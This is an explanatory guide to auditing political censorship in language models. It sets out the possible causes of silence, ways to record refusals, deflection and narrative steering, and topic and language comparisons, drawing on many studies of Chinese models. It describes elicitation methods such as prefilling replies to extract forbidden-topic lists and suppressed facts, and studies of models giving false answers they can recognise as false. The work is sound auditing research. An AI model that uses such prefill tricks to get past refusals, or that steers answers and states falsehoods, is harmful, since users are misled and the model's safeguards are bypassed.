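# Telling deliberate trained omissions apart from incidental gaps in a model's knowledge

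## The possible causes of a model's silence and what each predicts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learn from very large collections of text. Sometimes, when asked about a subject that is well documented elsewhere, a model declines to answer, changes the subject, tells only one side, or makes something up. Its response rarely shows whether the developer trained it to do this or removed the relevant text from the training material, or whether there was never much text to learn from.

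Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report that a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as "a Japanese scientist" known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Liu was a Nobel Peace Prize laureate who had called for an end to single-party rule and whom the Chinese government imprisoned. Either training that rewards false answers about dissidents or a guess based on little training data about Liu could produce this description, so one such answer isn't enough to identify the cause. Pan and Xu count wholly inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, but they add in a note that such answers can also come from sparse knowledge.

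### How a model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) so that it gets better at predicting text. Most of the model's information about people and events comes from this stage. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Given the opening of an encyclopedia entry on Liu Xiaobo, a base model continues writing the entry.

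Developers train deliberate omissions into a model during post-training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others. Post-training needs much less computing power than pretraining, and it mostly shapes how the model uses what it has already learned. A developer can therefore teach a model not to give an answer without removing that answer from the weights.

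Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run, inspect and retrain these open-weight models, and compare them with their base models if those are published too. But most people use models through a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Such a system can block a question or an answer without any change to the model.

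### Seven causes

The simplest cause is data scarcity, where there was too little text on a topic for the model to learn it and no one had removed any for that model. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left some kinds of information, such as accounts of collective protest, largely absent from Chinese digital text. A developer who trains on that text inherits the gap. The cause of the model's silence is still scarcity, even though government censorship produced the gap, because no one removed the text for that model.

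A model may be silent on a topic because its developer filtered that topic out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which amounted to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. They deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. Such a filter can also remove documents on neighbouring topics, so even a gap created by filtering may be unintended.

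Text on a topic can also be plentiful but one-sided. A model that learns a one-sided answer from such text, without any topic-specific training by the developer, has an inherited slant. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, matched more than 3.1 million documents in a public Chinese-language training set to news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Any company that trains a model on such a collection, wherever it is based, also trains it on the state's wording.

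Trained suppression is introduced in post-training and stops a model from stating what it has learned about a particular topic. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) relay a report that China's internet regulator has developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Suppression doesn't always produce a refusal. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models usually answer questions about the Uyghurs with falsehoods and occasionally with the truth. A suppressed model may also give a long answer that promotes one approved account, which is known as narrative steering.

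Unlearning trains an existing model to lose particular knowledge or stop using it, and many methods achieve only the second. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtering with an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Circuit breaking retrains the model so that forbidden text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while the activations for harmless text stay the same. This is meant to scramble the model's processing of the subject, but the facts may well survive elsewhere in the weights.

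General safety training can spread to a topic that no one singled out. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, gives a way to spot this. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative wordings, such as a prompt calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator, whereas Chinese models refused even a bare question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses a similar idea to measure censorship. It extracts the topic from a politically sensitive prompt, puts it into a standard template, and counts a refusal of the new version as censorship. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it would also count refusals that occur because safety training made a model oversensitive to a place name.

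The remaining cause is a service-layer filter, which is software outside the model's weights that blocks prompts or answers. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large give an answer critical of Xi, which then changed to a refusal. The model had already written the answer, so its weights evidently didn't prevent it. Other cases are less clear. In a transcript in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a summary of research on DeepSeek's censorship breaks off into a stock Chinese line declining the question, followed by a report of an unknown error. Frank got so many errors from several Qwen models served over the internet that their results were unusable, and reads this as consistent with filtering. It might be, but servers also fail for unrelated reasons. Running downloaded weights on one's own machine rules out the service as a cause.

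Several of these causes can act on one model at once, and China's rules make this more likely. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since November 2025. It tells providers to filter all training data for "illegal and unhealthy" information and to refuse questions that obviously solicit it, and it suggests fine-tuning for safety. A draft companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety matter, according to the introduction to its English translation. A model built under such rules might have less training text on a topic, a slant in the text that remained, a trained refusal, and a filter on top, so proving one of these would not rule out the others.

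### What each cause predicts

Each cause predicts different results when an auditor tests the model. The table shows what to expect from each cause acting alone. "Equally familiar" topics are ones that appear about as often in publicly available text. Relearning means retraining the model on the topic and watching how quickly the missing knowledge appears. An internal intervention changes the model's activations directly, for example by deleting the component that distinguishes politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones.

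| Cause | Do correct answers sometimes appear? | Worse than on equally familiar topics? | Does the base model know? | Speed of relearning | Does the model use facts supplied in the prompt? | Does an internal intervention restore true answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained suppression | Yes, in some samples or wordings | Yes | Yes | Fast | Unreliably; it may still refuse or steer | Often |
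| Unlearning | Seldom in ordinary use | Yes | Yes, if the unlearning came after pretraining | Usually fast, sometimes even after training on unrelated text | Often not | Sometimes |
| General safety training | Yes, in mild wordings | Mainly in provocative wordings | Yes | Fast | Yes, in mild wordings | Often, if it targets refusal in general |
| Filtered pretraining data | Only by luck or inference | Yes | No | Slow | Yes | No |
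| Inherited slant | Yes, mixed with the one-sided account | On framing more than on basic facts | It shares the slant | Depends on whether the other side was in the text at all | Yes, perhaps with the slant intact | Little effect expected |
| Data scarcity | Only by luck or inference | No; equally rare topics fare as badly | No | Slow | Yes | No |
| Service-layer filter | Yes, when the weights run without the service | Only through the service | Yes | Nothing to relearn | Not if the filter blocks the exchange | Unnecessary |

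Experiments support only part of this table. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering and circuit breaking. Their filtered models scored at chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, made good use of a passage containing the answer, and still resisted relearning after 10,000 training steps on the missing subject. Circuit breaking failed quickly under further training, even on unrelated Wikipedia text, but until then it kept models from using facts given in the prompt. The evidence on trained suppression comes from Casademunt and colleagues and from Frank. The cells on inherited slant and scarcity are mostly deduced from the nature of those causes, so an auditor has less reason to rely on them.

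Filtering and scarcity predict the same result in every column except the one on equally familiar topics. In both cases the text was missing from the training data, and nothing in the model shows why. They are probably the hardest causes to tell apart in practice. Doing so requires estimating how much text on the topic a developer would have collected without a filter, which depends more on what is on the internet than on the model.

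Two of the columns are easy to misread. A correct answer on a multiple-choice test may be weak evidence of knowledge. On the four-option biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest option scores 46 percent, while blind guessing would score 25. And a model can still have the relevant knowledge when an internal intervention fails to restore the truth. When Frank deleted the political component in four models, three gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, 72 percent of responses were fabrications of some kind, such as putting Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. Frank's explanation is that this model's facts about the events are entangled with the signal that they are sensitive, so deleting the signal damages the facts. An auditor who had seen only that result could have concluded that Qwen3-8B lacked the knowledge.

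### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that a model "censors" a topic tend to conflate three claims: that the knowledge is in the weights, that training targeted the topic, and that someone intended the result.

Extracting knowledge from a model shows that it is in the weights, provided that the prompt or the retraining did not supply it. Failing to extract it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public interface made it output pieces of *New York Times* articles that came from its earlier training and were not in the fine-tuning data. Ordinary users would have seen no sign of these articles.

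A model may know about a topic and stay silent without having been trained specifically to avoid it, since general safety training or a service-layer filter could be blocking the answer. Evidence of targeting has to come from comparison, either with matched topics or with the model as it was before post-training. Frank reports that GLM-Z1, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, answered all 32 English questions on topics sensitive to the Party but refused several of the Chinese ones. The English answers show that it had the knowledge. The Chinese refusals are not proof of targeting, because Phi-4, the Western control, also refused none of the English questions and about as many of the Chinese ones. All the Chinese questions had accusatory or provocative wording, so general safety training could account for some of the refusals in both models.

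Internal measurements have a similar limit. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to imitate a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still disagreed. With Qwen2.5 as the suspect, the prompts related to censorship ranked well above chance, scoring 0.54 or 0.30, depending on the measure of disagreement, against 0.16 for a random order. This is weak evidence, because only two of the 518 groups of prompts counted as relevant. Even a much stronger result would show only that the model handles the topic unusually. Haselhorst and colleagues write that training can produce such conditional behaviour "intentionally or not".

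Intentions belong to people, so the evidence for them lies in regulations, internal documents, lists of forbidden prompts and staff testimony. Waight and colleagues think that state media's influence on foreign models has so far been indirect and unintentional, although the state certainly meant to shape what its own citizens read. Pan and Xu's comparison points strongly towards regulation, but they caution that an observational study cannot establish that regulation caused the behaviour. Under the Chinese standard, models must refuse extreme questions and those that solicit prohibited content, but all other questions "shall be answered". The standard is good evidence that the authorities want control over what models produce, but it does not show whether anyone wanted a plain question about Liu Xiaobo to go unanswered or a nervous company went further than it had to.

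Conversely, an omission can be deliberate even when the model lacks the knowledge. If a developer filtered out every document about Liu, the training targeted the topic and someone intended the omission, but the model never learned about Liu.

Asking the model does not settle why it is silent, because the same training shapes its reply. Developers can teach a model to say "I do not know" as a polite refusal, and Pan and Xu include the phrase in their list of refusal keywords, alongside "sorry" and "I cannot". Some unlearned models say they do not know things that a little retraining brings back. A model with a real gap may never say so and may make up an answer instead.

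Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models did nearly as well as an uncensored model when asked to judge whether their own earlier answers were false. The same model can therefore give a false answer under one prompt and label it false under another, so neither output alone is good evidence of the model's knowledge. A model also has no record of its own training that would show whether the training targeted the topic or what anyone intended.

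A model's claim that it is censored deserves as much suspicion as its claim not to know something. In one experiment by Casademunt and colleagues, the prompt was the start of a document about a "censored Chinese AI system". It included that system's evasive reply and stopped where an unbiased AI was about to answer. The model continued with a franker answer. The facts in that answer can be checked against other sources, but the claim of censorship came from the prompt.

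## Recording refusals, deflections, omissions and slanted answers

A model's own explanation for leaving something out proves little, so an audit has to start with a record of the model's outputs. The auditor runs the model, finds the topics on which it behaves oddly, collects many answers, sorts them into categories, and checks that another person would sort them the same way. Every later test relies on this record, although it doesn't explain the behaviour.

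### Running the downloaded weights

The first step is to run the downloaded weights on one's own machine, because a chat service may hide answers that the model gives. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (NDSS security conference, 2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen the same 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. They decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server to compare what the server sent with what the page displayed.

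Some filters rejected the question before the model answered it. Others took effect after the service had searched the web, or while the model was writing. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a content warning. Of the 240 questions (80 in each language version), Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

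A block of this kind can look like a refusal by the model. Doubao displayed "Sorry, I can't answer your question" as if it were an ordinary reply, and DeepSeek blocked questions without warning. Repeating the question doesn't reliably distinguish a block from a refusal. Four of the services were consistent across runs when they blocked the question itself, but only 29 of the 349 questions that led to a blocked answer did so in all five runs, because the model words its answer differently each time and only some wordings trigger the filter. An auditor who got an answer in three runs out of five could easily mistake the filter for an inconsistent trained refusal.

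The auditor also has to run the right copy of the weights, and should record its numerical precision along with the model's exact version and settings. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested R1-1776-70B, which the company Perplexity had fine-tuned to remove DeepSeek's censorship. The full-precision version answered questions about Tiananmen Square. An 8-bit version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, none of which the full-precision version refused. Perplexity had checked the full-precision version during development but was serving the 8-bit one to customers, a problem it had fixed by April 2025.

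### Finding the topics

An auditor can start from topics that censors are already known to target. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) drew up 96 categories of sensitive topics from 1,965 deleted articles archived by China Digital Times, a media organisation that collects material removed from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write 1,164 more.

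Any cautious model would refuse many questions about China. Naseh and colleagues call it global censorship when the target model, DeepSeek-R1, and a set of reference models all refuse a topic, and local censorship when only R1 refuses or gives a biased or inaccurate answer. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political topics, largely because the prompts asked for something harmful. For their own set, they discarded every question that any of three reference models flagged as unsafe, and kept the remaining questions on which R1 gave a censored answer.

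This left about 10,030 English questions. R1 refused only 2.7 percent of them outright. It answered the other 97.3 percent with a stock response praising China or repeating the official position, so a search for refusals would have missed nearly all of the behaviour.

"Local" here means only that R1 differs from a few other models. Naseh and colleagues also define it as reflecting the owner's policies or intentions, but their procedure doesn't test that. R1 censored 100 percent of the English questions in this set because the researchers had selected questions it censored. When they translated the questions, the rate was 99.6 percent in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. Some of the drop could come from the selection, since R1's answers vary and it may censor a question once but answer it normally the next time.

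A new set of 30 questions per category gives a better estimate. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories, and two-thirds of the questions in the least censored category, the Great Leap Forward. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4 percent of the original 10,030 questions.

Rager and colleagues developed the Iterated Prefill Crawler to find topics that nobody expected, which a list built from known censorship can't do. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The crawler begins with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and a prefilled reply in which the model claims to remember the full list of forbidden topics. The model continues the list, and the program keeps the first ten items and removes duplicates.

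A model can easily make up such a list, so the crawler tests each topic separately. The model writes six requests for help on the topic, then responds to them without prefilled words. If it refuses at least three, the topic counts as refused and becomes a starting point for another round. An early version used only the question "What do you think of [topic]?" and missed refusals that depended on the kind of request, such as a request for the model's personal preferences.

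Rager and colleagues checked the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers published its safety training data, which covers 36 topics. They report in their abstract that the crawler recovered 31 of these within 1,000 prompts, but their breakdown by category adds up to 30, which fits the 83 percent they report elsewhere. Asking Tulu to list its forbidden topics recovered 77 percent with fewer prompts, so the crawler added little on this model.

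The crawler was much more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where direct questions failed to reveal the topics sensitive to the Party. This model and Perplexity's R1-1776-70B are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. All three refused many of the same requests about illegal activities. Of the Party-sensitive categories that the crawler had found, Llama refused none, DeepSeek's version refused all, and Perplexity's 8-bit version refused most. Because the models share a starting point, missing pretraining data is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek's refusals.

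These refusals had a recognisable form, which Rager and colleagues call thought suppression. DeepSeek-R1-70B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in a typical refusal it left the reasoning section empty and gave a stock apology. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96 percent of refusals had an empty reasoning section, but only 60 percent of the responses with an empty section were refusals. The rest included short harmless answers and longer ones that matched the Party's positions. When the researchers forced the section to be empty on 100 harmless questions, the model refused three, including one about types of tea. An empty reasoning section is therefore a good reason to read the answer closely, but it isn't enough to classify the answer.

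Naseh and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model, listed as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and got a very different result. It censored only about 15 of their 10,030 questions (0.15 percent). The two teams used different questions and different rules for what counted, and perhaps also started the model's reasoning differently. It is hard to say which result is more typical, and an auditor should probably try both kinds of question before concluding that a model is open on a topic.

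Rager and colleagues acknowledge that the crawler has limits. It finds only topics that the model can name, and it works only where the auditor can prefill replies. Because it looks for refusals, it would miss a model that answers every question with propaganda. It also can't distinguish intended refusals from ones that spread by accident from other training.

### Asking enough questions

After listing the topics, the auditor must decide how many questions to ask about each. Frank's screen of 46 models shows that a small set of questions can be badly misleading. Frank wrote 32 questions on topics sensitive to the Party and paired each with a similar question about somewhere else. For example, Frank paired Tiananmen Square with Kent State University, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. A model's score was the percentage of Party-sensitive questions it censored minus the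 percentage of paired questions it censored.

The first round used eight questions of each kind. Each answer therefore accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the rate, so a single changed answer can make a neutral model look biased. With 32 questions, each answer accounts for about 3 points.

| Model | Score with 8 questions | Score with 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 | +9 |
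| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 | +74 |

Kimi-K2's first score means that, across eight pairs of questions, it censored seven more of the Party-sensitive questions than of their counterparts. Its second score means a difference of about three across 32 pairs. In the larger round, 29 of the 38 models with usable data scored within 10 points of zero. Only four scored above +20: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B at +74, Amazon's Nova at +38, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at +21.

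Chance alone doesn't explain the reversals, which Frank attributes to noise. If Kimi-K2's true gap were nine points, eight randomly chosen pairs of questions would produce a score of +88 less than once in a thousand tries. More likely, the first eight questions were unrepresentative, or something else changed between the rounds, such as how many requests failed. The auditor needs different questions, spread evenly over the topic, because repeating the same eight would not fix an unrepresentative set.

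Even 32 questions leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that refuses none of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to 9 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If it refuses none of 16 questions, the limit is 17 percent, and with eight questions it is 31 percent.

The auditor should also ask each question several times, because a model's answers are partly random. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, ran every prompt three times on nine models that accept both images and text. They avoided a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, because it can hide occasional refusals. Their overall rates typically changed by about one percentage point between runs. Answers to a single question can vary much more, and the rare ones matter for this audit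 because a model that gives a detailed and correct answer once in 20 tries probably has the knowledge.

### Sorting the answers

The best-known scheme for sorting answers comes from Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), who distinguish hard from soft censorship in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. In hard censorship, the model explicitly refuses, or the user gets an error message or a placeholder instead of an answer. In soft censorship, the model answers but leaves out or plays down important elements. They use "censorship" loosely, without implying intent.

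Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3 percent were refusals and 8.8 percent were hallucinations, meaning they broadly failed to match the person's Wikipedia entry. Some models differed in how they avoided a subject. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, for example, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information that other models included.

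One study splits refusals into errors, canned refusals (the same text in reply to many different questions) and generated refusals, whose wording varies. It assumes that the first two come from filters and the third from fine-tuning. That is reasonable for a chat service, but Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gives its stock apology even when people run the weights privately, so fixed wording isn't good evidence of a filter.

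Omissions are harder to count, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues based that standard on what most models mentioned. They used another AI model to record whether each description linked the person to particular crimes, human rights or development goals. If at least 80 percent of the models mentioned a link, the researchers counted leaving it out as soft censorship. But most of the models were Western, and a crime-related link reached the 80 percent threshold for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Models that wrote shorter answers also tended to omit more.

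Writing the list of key facts in advance, from reliable sources, is safer, as Yang and colleagues did for each of their 200 images. Even then, an omission means little by itself. In their study, 84.7 percent of all responses lacked an expected fact or contained an error, and most of these failures were harmless omissions. An auditor has to know how often the model leaves things out on ordinary topics before drawing conclusions from a gap on a sensitive one.

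The scheme below combines these approaches and adds a category for claims of ignorance, which is particularly important for determining whether a model has a real knowledge gap.

| Code | What counts | Example | Innocent explanation to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The software returns a failure or moderation message and no answer | A "data inspection failed" message from Qwen's service | A server fault |
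| Canned refusal | The same refusal appears in reply to clearly different questions | DeepSeek's "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" | General safety training |
| Generated refusal | The model declines in wording that varies | A polite explanation of why the topic is unsuitable | General safety training |
| Claim not to know | The model states that it lacks the information | "I have no information about this person" | A real gap |
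| Deflection | The reply moves to another subject or a safer question | YandexGPT, asked about Hunter Biden, points to a web search | A vague answer from a weak model |
| Omission of key facts | The answer lacks a fact on the list written in advance | A life of Stalin without the accusations of genocide | A short answer |
| Narrative steering | The answer promotes one approved account | Calling a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center" | A fair report of the official position |
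| False statement | A claim contradicts reliable sources | Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist | A guess based on sparse data |

The auditor should mark each code separately, because several can apply to the same answer. In Frank's Chinese-language tests, human coders found propaganda in 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and wrong facts in 22 percent, so some answers had both.

Some published studies merge or drop categories that this audit needs to keep apart. Noels and colleagues count some claims not to know as refusals, and they exclude hallucinations on the grounds that no company would deliberately train a model to hallucinate. But an auditor needs to keep answers like Qwen3's falsehoods about the Uyghurs, which Casademunt and colleagues documented. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, count blocks by a service's content filter as refusals. That suits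 their question about what users can get, but it mixes two causes that this audit is trying to separate.

Deflection should have its own code because it can depend heavily on language, and a count of refusals alone would not show this. Liu and colleagues found what they call qualified deflection in 22.0 percent of answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2.2 percent in English.

### What a count of refusals misses

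Frank's results for Alibaba's Qwen models show that refusal rates can be misleading. Frank asked successive models 16 Party-sensitive questions in Chinese and had an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the answers for narrative steering, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

| Model | Release | Refused | Average steering in the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
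| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The newest models refuse least often but steer their answers the most, so counting only refusals would make the most controlled models look the most open. They scored about 1 on similar questions about Western events, so they don't write propaganda on every topic.

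The fall in refusals would be a weak trend by itself, because it rests on only four answers and the judge also tagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's replies as refusals. But Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern in four generations of Qwen models that accept images, with 2,412 responses from each. Answers that favoured the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 percent, while refusals went from 9.0 to 5.4, 2.0 and 4.6 percent. The models also differed in size, and the last in its architecture, so the comparison can't show that Alibaba changed its approach to censorship, but it does make it likely that a refusal count would understate the control in the newer models. Their simple search for refusal phrases caught 73 percent of the refusals but only 4.6 percent of the slanted answers.

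Scoring answers for steering also helps with GLM-Z1, which refused questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship but answered such questions in English. Phi-4 refused as many of the Chinese questions, but GLM-Z1's Chinese answers averaged 3.75 on the steering scale, compared with 1.83 for Phi-4's.

An auditor has to ask about each topic in several tones to tell topic-based refusals, like those of the Chinese models, from tone-based ones, like Phi-4's. Frank wrote English questions on each of eight topics in four tones (neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative). The Chinese questions used only the two harsher tones, so this test works only for the English ones.

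Deflection is a weaker sign of a trained omission. When human coders reviewed Chinese-language answers from four of the models, they found evasion in 59 percent of those from Phi-4-mini, the Western control, a higher rate than for any of the Chinese models. Perhaps a small model writes vaguely when it isn't sure of the facts. The coders found propaganda in 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but evasion in only 12 percent.

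### Checking the coders

Studies of this size usually rely on an AI model to sort the answers, and its mistakes become part of the results. Researchers use a statistic called kappa to measure how well two coders agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

People agree much more about refusals than about subtler categories. Two human coders of Frank's Chinese answers reached a kappa of 1.0 for refusal, 0.79 for propaganda, 0.68 for accuracy, 0.54 for wrong facts and 0.40 for evasion. A high overall agreement figure for a study can therefore hide a category that was coded inconsistently.

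AI judges can err in either direction. Among 96 answers, Frank's human coder found evasion in 16 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 32 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 45 percent. The human agreed with Gemini on only 14 of the 43 answers it marked as evasive, and classified most of the others as partly factual or as generic filler. These answers came from an experiment in which Frank altered some models' activations, so they may have been unusually hard to classify. Still, Gemini also produced the steering scores, and nobody has checked the perfect 5.00 for Qwen3.5 against human ratings.

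Yang and colleagues found the opposite error. Their two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, missed more than half of the answers that a majority of three human experts considered slanted. When the judges did call an answer slanted, the experts usually agreed. The two studies used different judges, instructions and categories, and the experts in the second study often disagreed with each other about slant. No general correction exists for AI judges, so an auditor has to measure the errors their own judge makes on the answers being audited.

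In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two people independently coded 100 responses, chosen to cover different models and types of request, then resolved their disagreements. The agreed codes became the standard for testing AI judges. For a censorship audit, the sample should include plenty of deflections and slanted answers, because refusals are easy to recognise and a sample made up mostly of them would overstate the judge's accuracy.

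The check has to cover every language in the audit. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers reviewed an AI judge's refusal labels in five Indian languages. Agreement was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements. Reading the disputed answers can reveal a few badly worded questions that the auditor can fix or drop. The researchers gave the judge only the prompt and the response, without naming the model that wrote it. The same precaution makes sense here, because a coder who knows that an answer came from a Chinese model may be quicker to see propaganda in it.

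Frank tried 20 AI models as judges of political answers and found that several refused to classify them. When a model refuses to classify an answer, a human coder should do it, because dropping those answers could remove the most sensitive ones from the audit.

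## Comparing topics, languages and countries of origin

A refusal rate is hard to interpret by itself. A model that declines 40 percent of questions about Chinese politics may refuse just as often on other topics, or most models may decline the same questions. An auditor who has only a model's outputs can test such explanations by comparing its responses to these questions with its responses on other topics, its responses in other languages, and the responses of other models.

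### Calculating the excess

Social scientists call the standard calculation a difference-in-differences. It needs a suspect model, a comparison model, a set of sensitive questions and a set of benign ones. The refusal rates in this example are invented.

| | Sensitive questions | Benign questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Comparison model | 3% | 1% | 2 points |

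The excess is 35 − 2 = 33 percentage points. Subtracting the suspect's benign rate removes the effect of its general caution, and subtracting the comparison model's difference removes whatever makes the sensitive questions harder for any model. With 100 independent questions in each of the four cells, the 95 percent margin of error is about 11 points either way, so chance would be unlikely to explain the excess.

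The calculation assumes that, without a special cause, the suspect model's refusal rate would have risen by two points, as the comparison model's did. It might instead have risen in the same proportion. The comparison model refused sensitive questions three times as often as benign ones. Tripling the suspect model's 5 percent rate on benign questions gives 15 percent, which leaves an excess of only 25 points.

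When rates are close to zero, choosing between a difference and a ratio can reverse a result. Yang and colleagues measured how often models described an image in a way that favoured the Chinese government's account. On sensitive images the rate was 18.38 percent for Chinese models and 5.92 percent for the others, and on benign images it was 3.54 and 0.37 percent. The rate therefore rose by 9.28 points more in the Chinese models, but it rose about fivefold in those models and sixteenfold in the others. The 0.37 percent represents only two responses, so Yang and colleagues sensibly report the difference and not the ratio. When their second AI judge scored the same responses, the 9.28-point gap fell to 4.70 points and was no longer statistically significant.

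Even if a model reliably omits much more on sensitive topics than on benign ones, the difference doesn't identify the cause. Trained suppression, filtered pretraining data and a service-layer filter could each produce it. So could data scarcity, if the sensitive topics are more obscure than the benign ones in the model's training data.

### Pan and Xu's nine models

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. In June 2023 they drew up 145 questions in the form "Please tell me about ...". They took the topics from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015. Pan and Xu asked each model the questions in random order in 100 separate conversations, although they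 couldn't get all 100 from Ernie Bot at each setting.

The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, averaged where Pan and Xu ran a model at more than one temperature.

| Model | Year | Refused | Average length in characters | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% | 172 | 8% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% | 422 | 9% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% | 182 | 18% |
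| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% | 272 | 22% |
| Llama 2 (US) | 2023 | 1% | 315 | Not measured |
| Llama 2 uncensored (US) | 2023 | 3% | 319 | Not measured |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 2023 | 0% | 516 | 7% |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2023 | 2% | 382 | 10% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 2025 | 0% | 981 | 8% |

Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the study mostly describes an early generation that made more factual mistakes than current models do.

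The clearest result is that every Chinese model refused more often than every American one. The difference in answer length is weaker. Pan and Xu excluded refusals and found that the Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average, but this gap depends heavily on GPT-4o, which writes very long answers. Without GPT-4o, the averages are about 359 characters for the Chinese models and 387 for the American ones.

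The results on accuracy are mixed. Pan and Xu call an answer completely inaccurate if it lacks the key components of a correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, must state that she is a journalist and was arrested. Only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek did significantly worse than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 did slightly worse than BaiChuan and ChatGLM. The rate of completely inaccurate answers appears to be a share of all responses, including refusals, which makes a model that refuses often look more accurate. BaiChuan's rate of 8 percent would be about 21 percent if refusals were excluded.

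Pan and Xu sort these inaccurate answers into three patterns. In a refutation, the model disputes the question. For example, one model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. In an avoidance, the model leaves out the main point. One described internet censorship as lawful management and never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. In a fabrication, the model makes something up, and their example is the answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist.

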